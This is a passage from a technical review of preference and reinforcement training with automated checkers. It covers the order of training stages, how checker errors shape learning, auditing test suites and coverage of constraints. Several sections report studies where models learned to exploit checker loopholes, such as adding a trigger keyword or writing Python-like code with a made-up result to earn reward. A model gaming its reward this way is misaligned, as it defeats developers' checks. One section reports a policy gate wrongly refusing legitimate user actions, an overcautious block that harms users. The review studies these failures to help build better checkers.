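This sum grows without limit as the probabilities π(y) approach zero. A failure drops out of freshly sampled data as it becomes rare, but in a stored set it keeps the same weight μ(y), so training keeps lowering the probability of an output that the policy has almost stopped producing. The paper concludes that training on stored failures eventually breaks the model unless something restrains it. It adds that early stopping and a KL penalty help only by ignoring some or all of the information in the failures.

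NPO's fading weight provides a restraint of this kind, and the choice of reference policy determines when it takes effect. In the published formulas, both stages use the fine-tuned model as the reference. If DPO has already lowered a violation's log-probability by 10, the second stage starts pushing against it at 54% of full strength. After a drop of 30, it starts at 9%. Resetting the reference to the model after DPO would start every stored violation at 100%, including those that DPO had nearly eliminated. Keeping the original reference limits the damage from stale failures, but it doesn't add the errors missing from the set.

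With only one batch of samples, the data for the second stage will be out of date in either order. Pairs make up 90% of the melody data, so running DPO on them first ensures that most of the data match the model when their stage begins. Sampling again for only the all-failed lyrics would remove much of the problem and take roughly a tenth of the compute used for the original sampling.

### Theories in which order does not matter

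Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, analysed an earlier schedule with two stages, called SACPO. It seeks the policy with the highest reward, minus the usual KL penalty, among those whose average safety score reaches a set threshold. If some policy meets the threshold with room to spare, the solution has the form

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(λ · g(x, y) / β)

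Here r is the reward, g the safety score, and λ a number that sets how heavily safety counts. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1. A developer can reach this policy by first training for reward with strength β, then training for safety with strength β/λ, using the policy from the first step as the reference.

The order makes no difference, because each step multiplies the answers' probabilities by its own factors. For example, three answers might start out equally likely. If training for reward multiplies their probabilities by 4, 4 and 1, and training for safety multiplies them by 5, 1 and 5, the combined factors are 20, 4 and 5. The answers end with probabilities of 69%, 14% and 17% in either order.

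Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove a similar result for DPO and related losses. If the reference policy is reset before each stage, each dataset changes the difference in log-probability between two outputs by a fixed amount, so the order of the datasets doesn't affect the total change.

The melody schedule does not satisfy the conditions of either result. Its formulas keep the original reference policy, so the policy that DPO produced does not appear in the second loss. The model retains what it learned from DPO only because the second stage starts from the DPO policy and stops before moving far from it. Tamine and colleagues also assume that each stage reaches a finite optimum. DPO on a checker's verdicts has no such optimum, and neither does the second-stage loss, which keeps falling as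 the failures become less likely.

Wachi and colleagues are also cautious about how well their method works in practice. Their bounds on lost reward and safety violations grow exponentially with the errors in estimating the two scores, divided by β. The guarantee is therefore very weak when β is small, unless the estimates are accurate.

### Experiments on order

To test SACPO, Wachi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the starting model. Training for helpfulness first or safety first generally gave similar results, but the results differed noticeably when safety came first and the KL penalty in the second stage was weak.

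They also tried different losses. DPO for helpfulness followed by KTO for safety did significantly worse than DPO for both, whereas KTO followed by DPO did well. The weak combination uses the same losses in the same order as the melody schedule, at least in name. This is only mild evidence against the melody schedule, because Wachi and colleagues gave the two stages different goals and could only guess that KTO is unsuited to safety training.

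Tamine and colleagues split UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers, into nine sets by origin. They trained four small models on three, six or all nine sets, each in three orders. Changing the order altered the models' preferences at most twice as much as changing only the random seed. Most of these runs used IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin and so fits the theory better than DPO.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on each of four pairs of goals in both orders and reset the reference policy between stages. The figures below are the percentages of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

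| Dataset | Order | First goal, after stage 1 | First goal, after stage 2 | Second goal, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
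| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback | instructions, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

Training on the second goal weakened the first in five of the eight runs. On HH-RLHF, starting with harmlessness gave better final results for both goals. On HelpSteer2, results for each goal were better when it came last. Instruction following and honesty reinforced each other, and their order changed the final results by less than two points. The gradients of the two stages were almost perpendicular in every run, so direct opposition between the goals probably does not explain why the first goal weakened.

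The two melody stages enforce the same rules, so they most resemble the goals that reinforced each other. It is therefore plausible that the second stage preserves what the model learned from DPO. However, Bhandari and colleagues used pairs in both stages, and training on failures without a preferred answer may have a different effect.

Order mattered far more in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, which trained the same Llama model on maths and open-ended chat. A checker scored the maths answers and a learned reward model scored the chat answers. All versions used DPO on freshly sampled pairs.

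| Training | MATH500, correct answers (%) | AlpacaEval, chat win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both mixed | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat after maths erased the maths gains and left the model below its starting point. The reverse order preserved the model's chat ability and even produced better chat results than chat training alone. This suggests that a stage whose reward doesn't depend on the rules can undo an earlier stage that taught them, so a developer who also trains on general preferences has good reason to put the rule checks last or include them throughout. The experiment is less informative about how to order two stages that use the same checker.

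### Other ways to use both kinds of data

A single run could replace the two stages. Training on a mix of maths and chat nearly matched training on maths alone and slightly improved on training on chat alone, so mixing pairs with unpaired failures is worth testing. The run could add the DPO and NPO losses together, or it could use the full KTO loss on everything, with passes as desirable outputs and all failures as undesirable ones. If each lyric in the melody data contributed one failure and nine in ten also contributed a pass, a weight of 1.1 to 1.7 on the passes would satisfy the rule by Ethayarajh and colleagues.

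Using KTO throughout has the drawback of treating the two outputs of a pair separately. In trials for the *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), DPO consistently did better than KTO on a mixture of preference datasets. Vo and colleagues also found that DPO did slightly better at translating old Vietnamese manuscripts, with a BLEU-4 score (a measure of word overlap with a reference translation) of 0.654 compared with 0.646. Training in separate stages, or summing the two losses, would keep DPO for the paired data.

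Filtering before preference training has better support. In Yu's experiment with the policy gate, fine-tuning on compliant runs lowered the violation rate, and DPO then lowered it much further. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports that combining the supervised and preference losses in one stage did worse than using them in separate stages. Meng and colleagues also did supervised training first, but on existing songs. They could have added a round of supervised training on the new melodies that passed the rules before starting DPO.

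Developers can also adjust the strength of the second stage after training. Wachi and colleagues made the safety stage deliberately strong, then averaged the model's weights from before and after that stage. Different mixing ratios gave different balances between helpfulness and safety without another training run. The same method would let a developer reduce the effect of the failure-only stage if that stage had harmed the melodies in ways the rules don't measure.

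Repeated rounds of training address stale data most directly. Motif's developers ran two rounds of DPO, starting the second from the best model of the first, but they used a different part of a fixed dataset each time. The evidence for sampling new outputs is clearer. In the maths experiments with Llama, DPO reached 53.7% on MATH500 with a fixed set of pairs and 58.9% with sampling from an updated model every 100 steps.

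Updating only the sampling model may not be enough, because the maths runs that kept the original reference policy were more likely to collapse into very short answers. On the chat tasks, updating the sampling model only every 100 steps made training unstable, so the developers updated it every 5 or 10 steps.

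## How wrong verdicts change what the model learns

Suppose kettle text C gives the right price after all but describes a toaster, so the checker passes it. The group now has two passes among its four outputs. In GRPO, the advantage of the correct text A falls from 1.73 to 1, and the toaster text gets the same advantage. Now suppose A is the only acceptable text, but the checker fails it because it gives the price as "24 euros 50". Every output in the group then fails, and the model learns nothing from the group.

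The same two errors have different effects in other methods:

| Use of the verdict | Effect of a false pass | Effect of a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on passes | The bad output becomes more likely | The good output drops out of the data |
| DPO on pairs | The bad output can be the preferred side | The good output can be the rejected side |
| NPO or NOPO on failures | The bad output escapes the penalty | Training pushes the good output down |
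| GRPO | The bad output earns as much as a good one | The good output earns as little as a bad one |

A false fail pushes the model away from a good output in every method that trains on failures, while fine-tuning on passes only leaves that output out of the training data. A false pass does the least harm in negative-only training, because the bad output never enters the loss. But NOPO still counts it as a pass, so wrongly passing the toaster text raises the weight on each remaining failure from 0.25 to 0.5.

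In DPO, many checker errors produce useless pairs rather than harmful ones. Suppose the earlier checker, which rejects 35% of wrong outputs and 5% of good ones, is used on a policy that gets 40% of its outputs wrong on every prompt. If a developer pairs passes and fails at random, the preferred output is good and the other is wrong in about 57% of the pairs. Both outputs are wrong in 26% of the pairs and good in 12%. A wrong output is preferred to a good one in only about 6%, because this requires both a false pass and a false fail.

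### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is really correct. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on another feature of the prompt or output, such as a keyword. Language models that act as judges make some random errors. *Veritas* (2026), which audits the official checkers of several benchmarks, found that one such judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. An ordinary program returns the same verdict on the same output every time, so its errors are systematic.

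When training samples many outputs, random checker errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a text about a kettle, and the checker wrongly passes texts about a toaster at random one time in five. The toaster texts get an average reward of 0.2 and a good kettle text gets 1, so training still favours the kettle. If the checker passes every toaster text, both get 1 and the reward no longer favours the kettle. With a stored batch, even a random error is permanent, because the developer checks each output once and reuses that verdict in every pass over the data.

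### When noisy rewards still improve the policy

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO. Let T be the share of good outputs that pass and F the share of bad outputs that pass. The theory depends on their difference:

J = T − F

On average, a good output's advantage exceeds a bad one's by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share w of bad outputs then changes at the rate

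dw/dt = −η · (J / σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, bad outputs die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, bad outputs take over.

The checker in the pairing example passes 95% of good outputs and 65% of bad ones, so J is 0.30. When 40% of the outputs are wrong, 83% of all outputs pass and σ is 0.376. The gap in advantage is 0.30 / 0.376 = 0.80, compared with 2.04 for a perfect checker, so the policy improves at about 39% of full speed. When only 10% of the outputs are wrong, more than half of this checker's fails are mistakes, as calculated earlier. But J is still 0.30, so in theory the policy should keep improving. The sign of J also matters for pairs, because with random errors, correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones whenever T is greater than F.

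Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificial errors in the reward. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But in practice training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models in this experiment scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

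Gupta and Joshi also cite a result that the theory does not explain. With rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured more closely how much random noise training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 problems from MBPP, the set of short programming tasks mentioned earlier. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for all the programs sampled for that problem.

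Without noise, the trained model averaged 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Its score stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, fell 2.0 points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of its advantages, so at 20% noise four updates in five push in the right direction and one in the wrong, which leaves 60% of the signal on average.

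Errors on individual programs did more damage than errors on whole groups, because they also distort the comparison within a group. The final score was 0.884 with no noise. At 10% noise, it was 0.883 when the researchers reversed the results of whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed all the results of single programs, and 0.852 when they reversed single test results. The last two scores come from only two runs each.

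Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. The score may have been so much lower with the smaller judge because that judge made more errors or because its errors were more predictable, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

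### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

To study predictable errors, Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started from an exact checker and built in one error at a time. The figures are the percentages of new problems solved on the first attempt:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
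| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Correct answers fail if they contain a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any output containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any output containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% at the same sampling settings. Random errors usually lowered scores by a few points, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false passes did much more harm, and their effects differed greatly between the two keywords. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. Soon nearly every output passed, and learning stalled. With "python", the model started writing Python-like code followed by a made-up result, so training rewarded a habit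 that produced wrong answers.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. This is the average advantage that outputs containing it would get from a perfect checker. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, and four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Frequency before training (%) | Conditional advantage | Correct answers at the end (%) |
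|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |

A common trigger that accompanies wrong answers ruins the model, while a rare one tends to disappear before the model can exploit it. A trigger that accompanies right answers spreads, and the model stops improving before it reaches the level it would have reached with correct verdicts. A developer who suspects a particular loophole could estimate how common its trigger is, and how often it accompanies wrong answers, from the untrained model's outputs if they can reliably grade a sample of them.

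The initial error rate is a poor guide by comparison. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but OLMo ended up worse than when near misses on both sides passed, probably because the error pushed all its answers in one direction. The theory of Rad and colleagues allows J to change during training, and it did in the runs where the checker accepted near misses on both sides. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer in those runs passed, which brought J close to zero, a change that measuring J only before training would have missed.

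When the checker wrongly passed outputs containing the keyword "python" only half of the time, the model no longer exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

Systematic false fails were mostly harmless because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. Similarly, a kettle checker that rejects "24 euros 50" will probably lead the model to write "€24.50", which makes little difference to the shop. The harm is greater when no acceptable output can pass. For example, if a checker rejects everything in one subject area, the model gets no useful signal there.

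### A weak test suite against a strong one

Egashira and colleagues added errors on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of tests. MBPP has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass all of them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. One version's reward came from the original tests and the other's from the extra tests alone. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps, using the same tasks, random seeds and settings for both. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the analysis before seeing the results. The final evaluation used 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar benchmark, and scored all programs with the extra tests.

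The model trained on the strong tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of the one trained on the weak tests. The 90% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.75, half of the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. That margin was generous, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others. The upper bound is about a third of the average gain, so the weak tests could still have prevented a noticeable part of a small improvement.

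The weak tests made the model trained on them look much better on the training tasks than it was. It earned 8.37 points more reward there than the model trained on the strong tests, but the two showed no comparable difference in ability on new tasks.

An audit that took little compute predicted which tasks would produce false passes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded outputs that were false passes during training. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Strengthening the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of all false passes.

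This study is the source of the earlier finding that only about half of such false passes on MBPP are really wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 false passes from the first model and confirmed real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5). The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Zhang's earlier classification put the share of real bugs at 68.84%, but that figure fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. The share was 45.37% for a second model, deepseek-coder-1.3b, and 62.78% for Llama-3.2-1B, whose failures Zhang examined less thoroughly.

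The checker often rewarded buggy programs, but this hardly harmed the model. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and false passes did not become more common during training. False passes also usually competed with correct programs, since all the passes were false in only 11.9% of the sampled groups with at least one pass. The "python" keyword may have had a different effect because it worked on every problem, so the model could earn the reward with one habit. An MBPP test accepts particular wrong programs for a particular task, which gives the model little to generalize.

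Weak evidence suggests damage on similar tasks. The same audit found weak original tests for 47 of the held-out MBPP tasks, and on these the model trained on the weak tests scored 1.60 points lower. However, Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the result was reversed for deepseek-coder.

The main finding applies to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and 400 training steps. False passes also did not increase in 800-step runs with the second and third models, although the test on Llama could have missed a small rise. A larger model might find loopholes that these models could not. The experiments by Zhang, Egashira, Plesner and Rad all used GRPO or close variants, so they do not show how much the same errors would harm DPO training.

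### Testing a checker before training

Zhang's audit needs a second, stronger checker. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses such a pair for fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs:

1. Write a few tasks with known answers.
2. Alter the answers in ways that should matter, such as a wrong tool name, and in ways that should not, such as an equivalent fraction.
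3. Run every version through the checker and through a stricter one.
4. Inspect each case that the checker accepts and the stricter one rejects.

Ray tried this on deliberately faulty checkers. They accepted 83.2% of the wrong maths answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none of the same cases. Because Ray planted the faults and designed the inputs to expose them, these rates say nothing about how often ordinary checkers fail. A more useful result is how much each added check helped with tool calls:

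| Checks in place | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| + the tool name is right | 374 |
| + the argument values are right | 187 |
| + there are no extra fields | 124 |
| + no field appears twice | 62 |
| + the output is the call and nothing else | 0 |

The method also found a gap in the math-verify library, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but never marked it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of these but could parse only 76% of the test outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool rejected all 80 of the faulty tool calls because it could not parse any of them. Fuzzing needs good outputs as well as bad ones, because a checker that rejects everything would have done just as well on this set, which contained no correct calls.

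Fixing one error can easily cause another. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) guards against this by testing each proposed rule on 5,000 stored examples and keeping it only if it makes no wrong decisions on them.

Developers without a second checker can test the one they have on bad outputs written by hand. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the researchers wrote 16 broken programs, and their tests caught 15. The tests missed a program that wrongly reordered the user's list because the only test for that fault used a list that was already in order. The researchers also tried to trace each test to a sentence in the task description, which exposed tests for things nobody had asked for.

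When a language model writes the checker, false fails need at least as much attention as false passes. In *VerifierBench* (2026), checkers written by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 correct outputs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the developers' own checkers, 24 of which caused false fails and 2 false passes. The developers had first blamed the model in all but one case. But *Veritas* found mostly false passes in official benchmark checkers, so a developer should test for both.

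Comparing verdicts with human judgments can show which error is more common. For *CAPITU*, a person judged 100 outputs without seeing the checker's verdicts. None of the 53 passes was wrong, but 8 of the 47 fails were. One response used enough connecting words but failed because some of them were missing from the checker's list. Training on those fails alone would have penalized a good output 17% of the time.

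Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through the checker and looking for legitimate actions that the checker refuses. In the experiment with the policy gate, 570 training runs completed their task, and the gate marked 71 of them as violations. In 26 of those 71, the gate had refused the action the user requested.

The refusals came from rules that matched the user's words too literally. One rule blocked a payment because the account number was in the bill the user wanted paid, not in the request. Another blocked calendar events when the user had not explicitly stated the title or participants. On a test task, the gate blocked a request to "add an event" because it looked for twelve request words, such as "schedule" and "change", and "add" was not one of them.

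The replay can reveal only mistakes about actions that the untrained model attempts, but it adds little work because the developer needs those runs for training anyway. Yu trained with the faulty rules unchanged, so the filter removed all 26 runs from the fine-tuning data. Those tasks also produced no preference pairs, because none had a run that both succeeded and passed the gate. The false fails therefore removed the examples that could have shown the model when the legitimate actions are allowed, though they did not directly penalize those actions.

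## Which constraints and situations the training covers

Training data can have gaps even when every verdict is correct. Rule coverage is the extent to which the rules test what the person wants. Context coverage is how well the training data show a guarded behaviour both where it is allowed and where it is forbidden.

For the shop's 50-word product description, the guarded behaviour is writing more than 50 words. Suppose the checker tests everything the shop cares about, including the price, the facts about the kettle and the tone, but every training prompt sets the 50-word limit. The training then covers every rule but includes no request for which a longer text is appropriate, so the model may also limit a user manual to 50 words.

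Suppose half the prompts set a word limit and half ask for longer texts, but the checker only counts words. The model can learn when to be brief because the prompts cover both contexts. Rule coverage is still poor, because a short text on the wrong topic passes.

### Training on some rules and testing on others

Gaps in rule coverage would matter less if learning some rules also helped a model follow others. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this with constraints that code can check. They added 29 new training constraints to the 25 types in IFEval and kept another 58 for their new benchmark, IFBench. One of the 58 requires two statements for every question, and others involve counting or copying part of the prompt. The researchers attached these constraints to 300 unpublished user requests so that both would be new to the models.

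For training, they added IFEval constraints and their own 29 to ordinary instructions, using a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. They then applied GRPO to the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, starting from its DPO version:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types seen in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (unseen constraint types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
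| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Some of what the model learned carried over to new rules, but it still followed them less than half as often as the familiar ones. It gained 41 points on rules about words but only 8 on rules about counting.

In further experiments, training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts have at most three in IFEval and two in IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained on their own 29 constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the number of IFEval types affected the IFBench score much less. They conclude that training on a greater variety of constraints helps generalization, but in this experiment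 performance improved mainly on the types they had added.

Many rules contain a number, and the range of numbers used in training also affects results. In one setup, the model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on separate ranges like these consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range matched those scores and often exceeded them. A developer who expects limits of around 50 words could therefore train on anything from 10 to 200 without much risk.

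The researchers also removed one category of constraint at a time. Leaving out length or keyword rules lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out rules about letter case or format barely changed it. The model had less to learn about format and letter case, because before training it already scored 94.2% and 82.9% on them, compared with 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length. The small change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned format rules from the other categories.

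Models that started from plain pretraining and reasoned before answering did better on new rules. Llama 3.1, the base model for Tulu 3, scored 54.1% on IFBench this way, almost ten points above the trained Tulu model, but four points lower on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning, though the cause is uncertain because the runs also differed in their starting model and in how much text the model could write.

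In a second format, the constraint comes after the model has answered a request, and the model has to rewrite its answer to meet it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.7% on ordinary IFBench prompts after training only on such rewrites, 45.9% after training on ordinary prompts, and 54.8% after training on both.

In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. Ai2 (2026), which created the benchmark, reported in May that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top in general ability. In the same report, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that training on coding or tool use rarely improves how well models follow precise instructions.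 High scores are weaker evidence of generalization than they were in 2025, because the 58 constraints and their checkers are now public and developers can train on similar ones.

### Rules about form and rules about content

Code can check all 58 new constraints, just as it can check the training constraints. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested in *LIFT* whether the learning extends to requirements about content. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the data with the 29 additional constraint types and, separately, on their own data. In their tasks, the model writes a document with an outline and must meet constraints attached to individual sections. Code checks some constraints, and a language model judges whether each section contains the required content.

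| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Trained on code-checked rules (%) | Trained on rules and content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| Their own benchmark | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training dataset mainly improved performance on the kind of rule it contained. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which include content requirements, allow a fairer comparison because neither dataset was modeled on them. Training on code-checked rules slightly lowered scores on both benchmarks, while adding content requirements slightly raised them. The differences are small, and the datasets also differed in topics and prompts, so this is only modest evidence that training on content requirements helps more widely.

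The same researchers also varied where a rule applies, this time with Qwen3-32B. In some tasks each rule applied to one section, and in others every rule applied to the whole text. Training on section rules alone raised the score on whole-text rules from 60.4% to 80.5%, while training on a mixture of the two raised it to 89.6%. Similarly, training on whole-text rules alone improved the score on section rules, but by less than the mixture did.

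A large dataset can still cover few kinds of rules. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found 8,887 code-checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts from VerInstruct, a widely varied collection of instructions. Required phrases, the number of paragraphs and the opening words made up 72% of them. *ScopeIF* (2026) similarly found that the constraints in earlier training sets cluster around a limited number of patterns.

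*VISA* tries to widen the range of constraints automatically. For each image, a model proposes new constraint types and a checker for each, and the system admits a type only if its checker passes a test. It then favours types that are still rare in the data or that the model being trained often fails. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on data from a fixed set of types lowered its average score from 60.8 to 60.2. Repairing failed examples raised the average to 61.2, tracking coverage and difficulty raised it to 63.1, and the full system reached 63.9.

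### Combining code with a judge

If the shop also wants a friendly tone, a simple program can't test for it. Peng and colleagues therefore divide constraints into hard ones, which cover length, format and keywords, and soft ones, such as style and content. Their method, VerIF, scores an output in three steps:

1. Code checks all the hard constraints and returns 1 if the output meets every one, otherwise 0.
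2. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, reads the output and returns 1 if it meets every soft constraint, otherwise 0.
3. The reward is the average of the two scores.

To choose this division, the researchers tested how often each verifier correctly identified which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke a hard constraint, code identified it 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke a soft constraint, code identified it 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. QwQ-32B was especially poor at checking keywords and lengths, which require counting. Using each verifier for the type of constraint it handled better gave 58.1% accuracy overall.

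The supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 was then trained with parts of the verifier removed. Multi-IF extends IFEval's instructions to several turns and languages. CFBench covers a broad range of constraints and uses a language model to grade whether responses meet them.

| Verification during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
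| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Training with code checks alone lowered the CFBench score by four points from its starting value. Peng and colleagues point out that about 77.7% of the constraints in their data are soft, so the code checks left most of each instruction untested. Code checks alone also gave the smallest gain on IFEval, even though it contains only the kind of constraint that code can verify. Adding code checks to a judge that already assessed every constraint raised the score on each benchmark by two to three points. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing the soft constraints.

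The quality of the judge matters a good deal. The IFEval score was 84.5 with QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, and 76.9 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that does not, even though code checked the hard constraints in both cases. But running QwQ-32B on eight GPUs took about 80% of the time of each training step. The researchers used 130,000 examples to train a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts. That judge needed only one GPU and produced an IFEval score of 80.0.

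Averaging the two scores lets a good tone partly make up for breaking a strict limit. A friendly kettle text of 63 words scores 0.5, the same as a rude one of 46 words. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a paper on training models to write their own tools, recommends using code to check any rule that it can test exactly, and giving the judge's credit only when the code check passes. The 63-word text would then score 0. This stricter reward suits limits that the output must never break, but a model that rarely meets them would receive little guidance about tone.

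Recent work mostly gives the judge more specific questions. VerIF has the judge give one verdict on all the soft constraints. In *Soft-SVeRL*, grading each checklist item separately worked better than a single overall verdict when the judge was less reliable. Better checklists and better judges both improved the trained model.

People can also write the checklists. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with criteria written by experts raised the share of criteria it met on new tasks by 15.5 points, to 73.4%. This almost matched the 73.9% of Qwen3-235B, a model nearly sixty times as large. In a separate test of whether models retain instructions over a long conversation, the score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. These results suggest that a small set of well-chosen criteria can improve a model's performance beyond the training tasks, but experts must be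 paid to write them.

Adding a judge allows training to cover more kinds of rules but introduces errors. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotations and measured an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In the VerIF experiments, the reward rose fastest when the judge checked everything, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the judge was easier to exploit than the code checks.

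### Actions that are sometimes allowed

Better rules do not solve the problem of context coverage. Yu examined it in the agents trained on the policy gate's verdicts. The count covered 3,345 runs on the training tasks and compared how often each tool appeared in a permitted use with how often the gate refused it. Yu then measured how often the trained agent still made permitted calls on new tasks:

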